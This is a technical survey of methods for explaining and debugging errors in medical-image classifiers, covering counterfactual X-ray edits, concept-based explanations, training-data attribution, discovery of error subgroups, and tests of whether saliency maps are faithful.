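Researchers can test how a classifier responds to signs of disease by adding them to a healthy patient's X-ray with software. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining two existing diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. It adds a limited amount of noise to a normal X-ray, then removes it step by step while following a written instruction, such as to add a mass in the upper right lung. Adding more noise lets the models change the X-ray more. The classifier isn't used to make the image, so the experimenter chooses what to change and then observes how the classifier responds.

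A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited films and found about 93% of them realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the films. It was present less often for emphysema and small lung nodules, and the researchers dropped both.

They then tested four chest X-ray models on normal films and their edited versions. In all four, adding one disease also changed the predictions for the others. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the film's ranking for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models treat signs of any disease as evidence of others, which is a shortcut if patients in the training data often had several diseases at once.

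To correct this, they trained a new model on real films and edited versions of them. Its AUC on new films was 0.746 for pneumonia and 0.901 for fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.678 and 0.766 for a model trained only on real films from the same source. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On films from a Spanish hospital, the AUC rose from 0.664 to 0.675 for pneumonia and fell from 0.841 to 0.833 for lung masses. Part of the improvement may come from having more examples of rare diseases. The new model also overcorrected. Each edited film had only one added disease, and the model tended to miss other diseases when one was present.

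### Separating the classifier from the generator

RoentMod also added an enlarged heart without being instructed to, in between 35% and 50% of films when the instruction was for another disease and in 92% when it was for fluid in the lungs. A model that reports an enlarged heart on a film meant to show only pneumonia may therefore be correct. A rise in the score for a hernia is harder to explain this way, but the experiment probably overstates how much the models rely on shortcuts.

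This is the main objection to generated counterfactuals. One network that nobody fully understands explains another, and people may mistake the generator's habits for the classifier's. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a paper from September 2026, make this objection and offer a method that needs no generator. Before the search begins, their software covers up parts of many images that the classifier calls diseased, to find a small set of pixels in each that is enough for that answer. For a new image that the classifier calls healthy, it then takes these steps:

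1. Find the stored diseased image that is most similar to the new one.
2. Take the brightness values of the pixels that were enough for the answer "diseased".
3. Place a small rectangle on the new image and move the pixels inside it towards those values, a little at a time, until the classifier answers "diseased".
4. If this fails, try again with a larger rectangle.

The researchers count an attempt as a success only if the change is also small:

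success(x, x′, t) = 1 if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and D(x, x′) < t, otherwise 0

Here t is the largest change allowed. The method succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans with a strict limit, and on 67% of 277 skin images with a looser limit on one measure of distance. A GAN and a diffusion model usually needed larger changes. They succeeded more often on the skin images once the limit was loose enough, but some of their results showed what looked like a different growth. The GAN's altered images also resembled one another much more than the originals did. It had apparently learned one alteration that produced the desired classification and applied it to every image, which is good evidence for the objection.

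Without a generator, the method may produce a change that does not look like a disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this, since an investigator would want to know if a meaningless grey patch makes a classifier report a tumour. But a patch can also confuse a classifier merely because real scans never contain one, and such a result does little to explain errors on real scans. The method replaces the generator's learned tendencies with choices that people make and others can at least inspect, such as the shape of the rectangle and the measure of distance. The experiments covered only changes from healthy to diseased, which could help to explain a missed tumour but not the hip patient's false alarm.

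### Explanations in terms of concepts

Viewers of an altered image have to work out for themselves what has changed. The dermatologists each spent at least two working days doing this. Concept methods instead start from a list of named concepts, such as "ruler" or "irregular pigment network", and look for each one inside the neural network.

**Concept activation vectors.** The investigator collects perhaps 100 images that show the concept and 100 that do not, and records the output of one layer for each. A simple linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept. If h is the layer's output for a misclassified image and d is the wrong class's score minus the right one's, then

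sensitivity = ∇d(h) · v

measures how fast d grows as the image's representation moves towards the concept. A positive value for "ruler" means that a little more "ruler" would favour the wrong class.

**Conceptual counterfactuals.** Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use these vectors to correct a single mistake. Their method leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the layer's output by adding or removing concepts:

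minimise −ln p_y(h + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ) + α Σᵢ|wᵢ| + β‖w‖

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and cᵢ is the vector of concept i, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds as much of the concept as the strongest example contained. The terms with α and β keep the weights small and most of them at zero, so that the explanation names only a few concepts. The method also forbids adding a concept that the image already has or removing one that it lacks. If a network mistook a zebra for a wild dog, "stripes" might get a positive weight and "polka dots" a negative one.

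To test the method, the researchers built 20 networks with planted shortcuts. In one, every training photo of a dog had snow in it, so the network often failed on dogs without snow. Across the 20 networks, the planted concept was among the top three for 95% of the misclassified photos, compared with 4% for networks without the shortcut.

They also tried it on medical images. A network that classified skin conditions had trained on 259 photos of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified photos of the condition on dark skin, "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would have helped most. But the network was right on only 20% of all photos, so it had many other reasons to fail. Another network had learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays taken from the front or back. "Side view" was the leading concept for each of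 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side. This explanation agrees with what a cardiologist would expect, but confirming it would also require the scores for side views that the network classified correctly.

**Concept bottleneck models.** An engineer can also build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first scores each concept and then calculates the class from those scores alone. Suppose that the log odds of melanoma are

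2 × (irregular pigment network) + 1.5 × (blue-white veil) − 2

and that a harmless mole gets concept scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The log odds are 0.7, a probability of 0.67. If a dermatologist sees that the pigment network is regular and sets its score to 0, the log odds fall to −1.1 and the probability to 0.25. The correction shows that the model misread a concept. If every concept score had been right, the fault would have been in the final formula or in the list of concepts. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) combines this design with counterfactuals. The design has to be in place from the start, so it cannot explain a network that a hospital has already bought. The scores can also carry information beyond their names, in which case changing "blue-white veil" changes more than the veil.

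All three methods depend on the list of concepts. When the true concept was missing, the method from Abid and colleagues tended to name related ones, which may help or mislead. For skin images, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists suspect concepts such as rulers, plasters, ink markings and hair, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) tests concept audits by planting artifacts in the images.

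### Features inside medical image networks

Sparse autoencoders, which were also used to predict failures in outlining prostate tumours, find features without being given a list of them, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, found that the features a sparse autoencoder extracted from a chest X-ray model were easier to interpret than the model's raw numbers. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, examined two networks on 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. Ten features preserved 87.8% of one network's performance at recognising anatomy. A language model described 100 features from each network, and a separate run of the same model had to pick the right description of each feature from five. It succeeded for 70 features of one network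 and 83 of the other, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

None of this explains an error, because the study's scans excluded disease. The study also found that a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the numbers inside a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, almost as well as those inside a trained network. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that the features mean anything.

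Other researchers have looked at features when answers go wrong. *PSF-Med* (2026) studied a medical model that sometimes changes its answer when the user rewords the question, and examined features in the layer that best predicted such changes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, went further and intervened. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick out misleading cues automatically in a chest X-ray classifier whose training data linked such cues to the diagnosis. They then trained the classifier with an extra penalty,

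L = L_task + λ × average of a²

where a measures how much the cue contributes to the output. The penalty lets the network go on detecting the cue as long as its answer does not depend on it. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of X-rays rose to the highest level possible in that experiment. This connects a feature to errors much more firmly than a description does, but in an artificial setting where the misleading link was unusually strong.

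A network can also contain a conspicuous feature that explains few or none of its errors. The component that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found, which gives heavy weight to corner text on X-rays, has close counterparts in two other transformers. It also remained after further training on X-rays, when 121 of the 123 affected images were still affected. But disabling it in a second X-ray classifier changed only 0.5% of all answers and again had no special effect on affected images.

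### More than one way to correct an error

Even a faithful counterfactual shows only one way to correct the answer. Suppose that on the hip patient's film, the corner mark adds 4 to the log odds of pneumonia, the raised shoulders of a patient lying in bed add another 4, and everything else contributes −4.5. The total of 3.5 gives the confidence of 0.97. Either removing the mark or lowering the shoulders brings the total to −0.5, which corrects the answer. A generator that looks for the smallest change would probably erase the mark, because it covers fewer pixels, and the engineer might never learn about the shoulders.

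Abid and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network on 50 photos of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed. When the network misclassified a dog, adding either water or a bed to the photo could make it classify the dog correctly. Their rule was not to add anything already in the photo. This excluded water for a dog beside a lake, but both explanations remain possible for a dog in an empty room.

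A change can also correct an answer without removing the cause of the error. Any change that lowers the log odds by more than 3.5 is enough, including one that adds evidence for "no pneumonia" unrelated to the mark or the shoulders. It is therefore worth running the search several times, each time forbidding the changes already found or restricting it to another part of the film, and comparing the results. If the searches find both the mark and the shoulders, the hospital can hide the mark by masking the corner of every film, but it cannot ask these patients to stand to change how their shoulders appear.

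## Tracing an error to training data and to groups of similar errors

Masking cannot hide the raised shoulders, so the network will need retraining. To retrain it, an engineer needs to know which training films led it to associate the shoulders or the corner mark with pneumonia. The hospital also needs to know how many other patients the fault affects.

### Similar training films

In the simplest search, the engineer retrieves the training films whose outputs in the layer before the class scores are closest to the output for the hip patient's film. Some misclassification detectors use the same distance. If most of the nearest neighbours are bedside films of patients with pneumonia, the engineer has a lead with very little effort.

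But a similar training film may have had no part in the error. If the network easily learned to classify that film, the film hardly changed the weights. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained the last layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise one fish were of dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found that similarity scores often look convincing but cannot predict how a deep network's output would change if it had trained on different data.

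### What removing one film would change

The engineer wants to predict whether the network would still have misclassified the hip patient if it had trained without a particular film. Answering this directly for each of 100,000 training films would mean retraining the network 100,000 times. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimate the answer from the already trained network.

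Let L(z) be the loss on case z, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a classifier it is usually −ln of the probability of the correct class. If the network trained on n films, removing film z changes the loss on the misclassified film t by approximately

ΔL(t) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on film z changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records how steeply the average loss on all the training films rises as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts ∇L(z) into the shift in the weights that removing film z would cause. This shift is larger in directions where the average loss rises less steeply. The gradient ∇L(t) then converts the shift into a change in the loss on film t. A negative result means that the network would have done better on film t without film z.

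Suppose a network has only two weights and film z pulls on each with a strength of 2. The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, so H⁻¹ multiplies the pulls by 0.1 and 2, and removing the film shifts the weights by 0.2/n and 4/n. If ∇L(t) is (−3, −1), the loss on film t changes by (−0.6 − 4)/n, or −4.6/n. Without the Hessian, the estimate would be −8/n, and three quarters of it would come from the first weight, which hardly moves.

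Koh and Liang tested this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data on 20,000 patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers calculated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three readmitted children pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

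This result is unusually clear because the problem was easy. The model was a logistic regression, with one weight per feature and no hidden layers, and its loss has a single minimum, as the formula assumes. The researchers had also planted the cause, which involved only four patients. If the pneumonia network learned to use the corner mark from 2,000 bedside films, removing one would leave 1,999 showing the same pattern, so each film could have a tiny influence even though together they caused the error. Koh and Liang left open the effect of removing a whole group.

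Influence can also help find wrong labels in the training data. After flipping 10% of the labels in a collection of 4,147 emails, the same researchers checked the most influential emails first. They found the flipped labels faster this way than by checking emails at random or by starting with those that had the highest loss.

### Cheaper estimates for deep networks

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. There are ways to avoid storing the whole matrix, but deep networks also violate the formula's assumptions, because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum and the Hessian may have no inverse. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), researchers therefore usually replace the Hessian with an approximation and add a small constant along the diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. They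 may also average the scores of several networks trained from different random starts.

**TracIn** leaves out the Hessian. It uses copies of the network saved during training and adds up

Σ_c η_c × ∇L_c(t) · ∇L_c(z)

where c is a saved copy and η_c is the size of the training steps at that point. The score is high if training on film z repeatedly moved the weights in a direction that also reduced the loss on film t. It is strongly negative if those steps made film t harder to classify correctly.

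**TRAK** turns the problem back into one that statisticians know how to solve:

1. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, so that the gradient for each film serves as that film's list of features.
2. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks millions of numbers to thousands while roughly preserving the relations between films.
3. It applies a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
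4. It repeats this for a handful of trained networks and averages the results.

To test such scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the scores of its examples, then checked whether ordering the networks by these totals matched ordering them by their actual outputs. TRAK could match a method that requires thousands of trained networks, using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation. Influence functions and TracIn did much worse.

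*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's linear approximation adds a substantial error but still separates very influential training examples from unimportant ones. Shrinking the gradients too far can destroy that separation. The proofs only cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many deep networks.

Checking the effect of a single example is difficult because training is partly random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining a small network after removing one example at a time. The outputs varied so much from run to run that the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero, and it rose only after averaging over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to check 50 examples in this way, even though its training set had only 1,024 short texts.

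An influential example may also lack the property the investigator cares about. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only test cases that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, so they knew which sentences had made the difference. Three kinds of influence estimate pointed to relevant sentences on average, but not always to ones with the pattern or fact. The same could happen with X-rays if the highest scores went to films from the same scanner, whether or not they showed the mark.

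An engineer can still use the scores to draw up a shortlist of training films. If most of them are bedside films of patients with pneumonia, the engineer can retrain the network several times without those films, and several times without the same number of randomly chosen films. If the error disappears only when the bedside films are removed, they contributed to it. Deleting them permanently would be a poor fix because the network would no longer learn from the sickest patients. Adding bedside films of healthy patients would break the link between bedside films and pneumonia while keeping the sickest patients in the training data.

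### A failure hidden in an average

The network's error on the hip patient matters far more if the network makes it regularly, but overall results can hide a regular error. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 700 of which show a chest drain, which means that treatment has begun.

| | Films | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
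| Without a drain | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 845 | 155 | 84.5% |

The network misses 40% of patients who have not yet been treated with a drain, the ones who need the diagnosis, even though its overall sensitivity of 84.5% might be acceptable. These untreated patients account for 30% of the films and 77% of the missed cases. In an emergency department where only 30% of patients already have a drain, the network would find just 70.5% of collapsed lungs.

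*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a real network. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test films for drains, which appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The overall AUC of 0.87 concealed a gap between 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network did much worse on untreated patients, but these figures don't prove that it relied on the drain, because treated and untreated lungs may differ in other ways.

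Drains remain a problem when building such a network. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* mentions another model with an AUC of 0.92, for which about half of the positive films showed drains. The researchers excluded films with drains from their own study and still achieved an AUC above 0.94. This rules out the drain as a shortcut, but it also means the network was not tested on treated patients.

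Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unlabelled subgroups hidden strata, and some of them involve no shortcut. For example, a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which were rare and hard to see. With so few subtle fractures, the true sensitivity for them could be from about 75% to 97%.

The radiologist had labelled the types of fracture in advance, which works only for types that someone thinks to label. Reviewing errors by eye can reveal an unexpected pattern, such as the missing drains, but a reviewer may miss a rare one. Developers can also use hospital records to group the films, although *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

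### Finding error groups automatically

Software can search for groups that nobody has labelled. It describes each film with a list of numbers, gathers films with similar numbers into clusters, and looks for clusters with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version on the collapsed-lung films, taking the numbers from the network's layer before the class scores. Only 17% of the films in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On X-rays of bones, the same procedure barely separated the subgroups they already knew about.

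**Domino.** A network's own layers may not record the property that its errors have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore used a separate model that had learned to place images and their written descriptions close together in a shared space. Their method divides the films into groups by maximising

Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

where Sⱼ is a group, uᵢ is the position of film i in the shared space, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the network's answer. The term with uᵢ favours groups of films that resemble each other, and the terms in square brackets favour groups with the same kind of error, such as false positives. The investigator sets the balance between the two through γ. To name a group, Domino takes its average position, subtracts that of the group's most common class, and finds the phrase that best matches the direction left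 over.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of data, model and known error group, drawn from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photos, Domino ranked the correct name first for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of group. For error groups that arose from a misleading correlation in the photos, where the method would be most useful for finding shortcuts, sorting images by their label and the model's answer worked better than Domino's clustering. The researchers warn that such a tool could give people a "false sense of security", because a model may be failing on groups that the tool did not find.

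*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extends Domino beyond images to radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each X-ray. The researchers trained chest X-ray networks with three planted faults and repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured precision at ten, the share of the ten most typical X-rays in a discovered group that belonged to the planted group. For comparison, they measured how common the planted property was among all errors.

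| Planted fault | Images only | Best combination | All errors, ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices linked to the answer | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and technical data) | 0.47 |
| Too few side views in training | 0.62 | 0.91 (technical data only) | 0.30 |
| Wrong labels on frontal views | 0.67 | 0.74 (reports and technical data) | 0.67 |

The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because the technical data record whether a film is a side view. With wrong labels, grouping often brought no improvement, and more than half of the runs that used technical data alone produced no valid group. All the figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each run produced up to five groups and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted fault. An investigator who did not already know the fault could not tell which group that was.

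*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool that groups misclassified images by comparing their heatmaps rather than the images themselves. To make a heatmap for every layer, HUDD passes each image's class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions. It then repeatedly merges the images with the most similar heatmaps into clusters, and keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.

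The researchers applied the method to six networks for cars, most of them for watching the driver. Engineers who looked at five images per cluster would inspect 1.5% to 23% of the errors. For a network that classified where a driver was looking, one cluster contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, and another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. Four of the networks used simulated images. For three of these, the researchers could list plausible causes of error beforehand in terms of the simulator's settings, and 57% to 88% of the clusters matched a listed cause.

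A follow-up, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), explains how engineers use the clusters. They treat each cluster as a situation where the network is likely to fail, then estimate how often it will occur and how dangerous it is, and identify what could be done about it, as car safety standards require. HUDD also selects new images that resemble the clusters for retraining. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the best simpler selection method scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than HUDD.

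*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by the concepts that a network misjudged. It works only for concept bottleneck models, which calculate the class from scores for named concepts. The method selects the concepts that most affect the answer on misclassified images, clusters the images by their scores for those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that define it. On four sets of photos and digits with known error groups, its precision at ten was between 0.78 and 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. None of the data was medical. Someone also has to supply the concept labels, and the bird photos needed more than a hundred.

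The names can also show which part of the model failed. In one cluster of handwritten digits, the model misread a 3 as a 2, so the error was in recognising the concept. In another, it recognised both digits but added them incorrectly, because that pair was almost always red in the training data and was not red in these examples.

**Spectral analysis.** Some errors may depend on image properties that no report or concept list mentions. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, measured how each X-ray's signal divides between coarse shapes and fine detail, and clustered the X-rays by that profile. Performance varied more between these clusters than between random clusters matched for size and share of diseased X-rays, sometimes almost twice as much. Cluster size and disease share therefore cannot explain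 the extra variation.

Their most striking result was for detecting fluid around the lungs, on films from a hospital that the network had not trained on. The AUC was 0.645 in the worst group, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 when the researchers divided the films by age, sex or direction of the X-ray beam. They also report an AUC of 0.645 for the outliers, a group they made by merging every cluster with fewer than ten films. If the two are the same group, its films may have nothing in common except being unusual. The network did better on the outliers than on the average film in two of nine comparisons. The researchers looked for a visible or demographic difference that would explain the failures and found none, so a hospital could send such films to a radiologist but would not know what to fix.

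### When a group is not an explanation

A search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of films at random, and software divides 4,000 films into 200 groups of 20. About three groups will contain at least four errors, an error rate of 20% or more. Someone will probably think of a reason for each. The remedy is to define the group on one set of films and measure its error rate on another, which is hard when the group is small.

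HUDD and CB-SLICE cluster only the errors, so they omit the comparison of error rates that defines an error group. Even if every image in a cluster shows a driver with thin eyes, the network may classify thousands of other thin-eyed drivers correctly.

A description can fit a group of errors and still be wrong about their cause. Konforti and colleagues examined a model that mistook some land birds for water birds in photos with water in the background. The background alone does not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. In one cluster of errors, the model had wrongly judged the birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Domino described a group of misclassified women as "man", which repeats the error rather than explaining it.

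In the chest X-ray experiment with wrong labels, the word that best distinguished the error group was "portable", because the researchers had planted the fault in frontal views, which portable machines take. The same word would describe the hip patient's group in the earlier example. That group is real, since the network made errors on 5% of bedside films and 0.05% of the others. But portable X-rays have a corner mark, show raised shoulders and are usually of very sick patients. To find out which of these causes the errors, an engineer has to change one of them on the films in the group while keeping the others the same.

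## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Checking that the heatmap or counterfactual correctly pointed to the corner mark could save an engineer weeks of needlessly retraining the pneumonia network to ignore it. Explanation software almost always returns an answer, even when the network has learned nothing or the method cannot detect what the network relies on, and the heatmap looks just as convincing in those cases.

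Few researchers carry out this check. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, reviewed 387 studies and found only 17 that reported any evaluation of the explanations. Ten of the 17 relied on the judgement of experts or other readers, four measured faithfulness or stability, and three examined clinical usefulness. The reviewers worked mainly from abstracts and database records, so they may have missed tests described only in the full texts.

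### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

The most familiar test in medical imaging compares the region that a map highlights with the region that a specialist outlines as diseased, but it gives the weakest evidence of faithfulness. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to seven attribution methods and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined it again to show how closely people agree. The study measured the overlap between two regions as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It also counted hits, where the highest point of the map lay inside the outline.

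Grad-CAM generally did best, but in the study's preprint its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The network detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap can have more than one cause. The network may be using a shortcut that the map correctly shows, or it may be using signs of the disease while the map highlights the wrong place. An engineer who rejected every map that missed the lungs would reject a correct map of the hip patient's film.

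Good overlap with experts' annotations can also be misleading. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged the boxes that experts had drawn around pneumonia and used the result as the map for every new X-ray. This fixed map matched the experts' boxes better than seven of the eight attribution methods did, even though it contained information only about where pneumonia usually appears and none about any network.

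An explanation of a false positive cannot be compared with an outline of the disease, because there is no disease to outline. Saporta and colleagues took their main measurements only on X-rays where the finding was present and the network had detected it.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map of the same picture after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not have depended on that learning.

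Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values at each ReLU, produced almost the same maps throughout. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a neural network. When networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero.

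In the integrated gradients maps, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, but which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it changed almost at once. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, so the bright parts of a picture tend to stand out whatever the network has learned. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily mistake the random network's map for a real explanation.

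The result of this test also depends on the data. When Arun and colleagues randomised a chest X-ray network, guided backpropagation passed. XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, failed, although it had matched the experts' outlines best. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the class. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. A photo of a single bird may be a poor test because it contains little else to highlight.

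Even a clear pass proves little, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong feature.

### Deleting the highlighted evidence

A deletion test checks an individual explanation. The investigator removes the highlighted region, runs the network again and compares the effect with the effect of removing other regions of the same size. If removing the corner mark lowers the log odds of pneumonia on the hip patient's film from 3.5 to −0.5, and removing any of 99 random patches has a smaller effect, the corner matters more than an arbitrary part of the film. Without the random patches, the investigator could not rule out that removing any patch would have changed the answer.

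The test also works in reverse, by keeping only the highlighted pixels. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports such a test on chest X-rays, measuring how well the network maintained its class score when different shares of the image were kept. A variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. Keeping random pixels scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594, although its maps looked more focused and easier to interpret. The researchers advise caution with this measure.

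That caution is justified, because a film with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. Keeping random pixels spread across the film may preserve more of its general appearance than keeping one compact region. The score therefore depends partly on how the network classifies films with missing pixels, and a low score does not prove that Grad-CAM's maps were wrong.

### Planting a shortcut

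Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary trained network relies on, so researchers cannot check an explanation of it against a known answer. In a known-answer control, they build a network that relies on a feature they chose and check whether the explanation method finds it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photos of dogs. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For the sound networks used as a comparison, the limit was 10%.

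When an X-ray had the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, but they often did so even for networks that did not rely on it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, the four methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

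Such false alarms make a highlighted corner mark much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method highlights the mark on 90% of films if the network relies on it and on 60% if it does not. An engineer who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing the mark highlighted on one film should then put the probability that the network relies on it at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If the false alarm rate were 5% instead of 60%, the probability would be about 0.95.

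An investigator who does not suspect the tag may examine only X-rays without it, and the explanations for those X-rays contained no clear sign of the problem. Concept activation vectors, which measure how a named concept affects a class score, revealed the tag and the stripes only when the researchers had included them in the list of concepts.

The researchers then showed 200 people a dog-breed classifier and asked whether they would recommend it for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only the classifier's answers, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a flawed classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, so the explanations made people more doubtful but not enough to reject it. Among those who were warned, only the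 participants shown concept activation vectors rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut, and its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective. When someone already suspects a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing inputs that contain it and explaining the class it is thought to favour. For the pneumonia network, that means mapping the pneumonia score on films with a corner mark.

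### A melanoma audit that failed its first test

A hospital tag is a much simpler feature than the signs dermatologists use. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) published known-answer controls for such signs in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, to test an audit that used counterfactuals. A diffusion model generated images of skin growths from settings for seven signs on a dermatologists' checklist. The researchers raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise the same, and measured the change in a classifier's log odds of melanoma.

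Only four of the seven settings changed their own sign more than any other setting did. They were those for pigment network, pigmentation, blood vessels, and faded, scar-like areas. Even these were imprecise. Raising the pigmentation setting increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and another sign, blue-whitish veil, by 7.2, according to a separate network that scored the images.

To test the audit, the researchers trained one network to detect pigmentation, another to detect the veil, and a third on shuffled melanoma labels. They decided before the first run that the audit would be valid only if it identified the right sign for each of the first two networks in at least three of four sets of starting conditions, and found only a weak response in the third network. It identified pigmentation in all four sets but the veil in none, so it did not meet their standard for validity.

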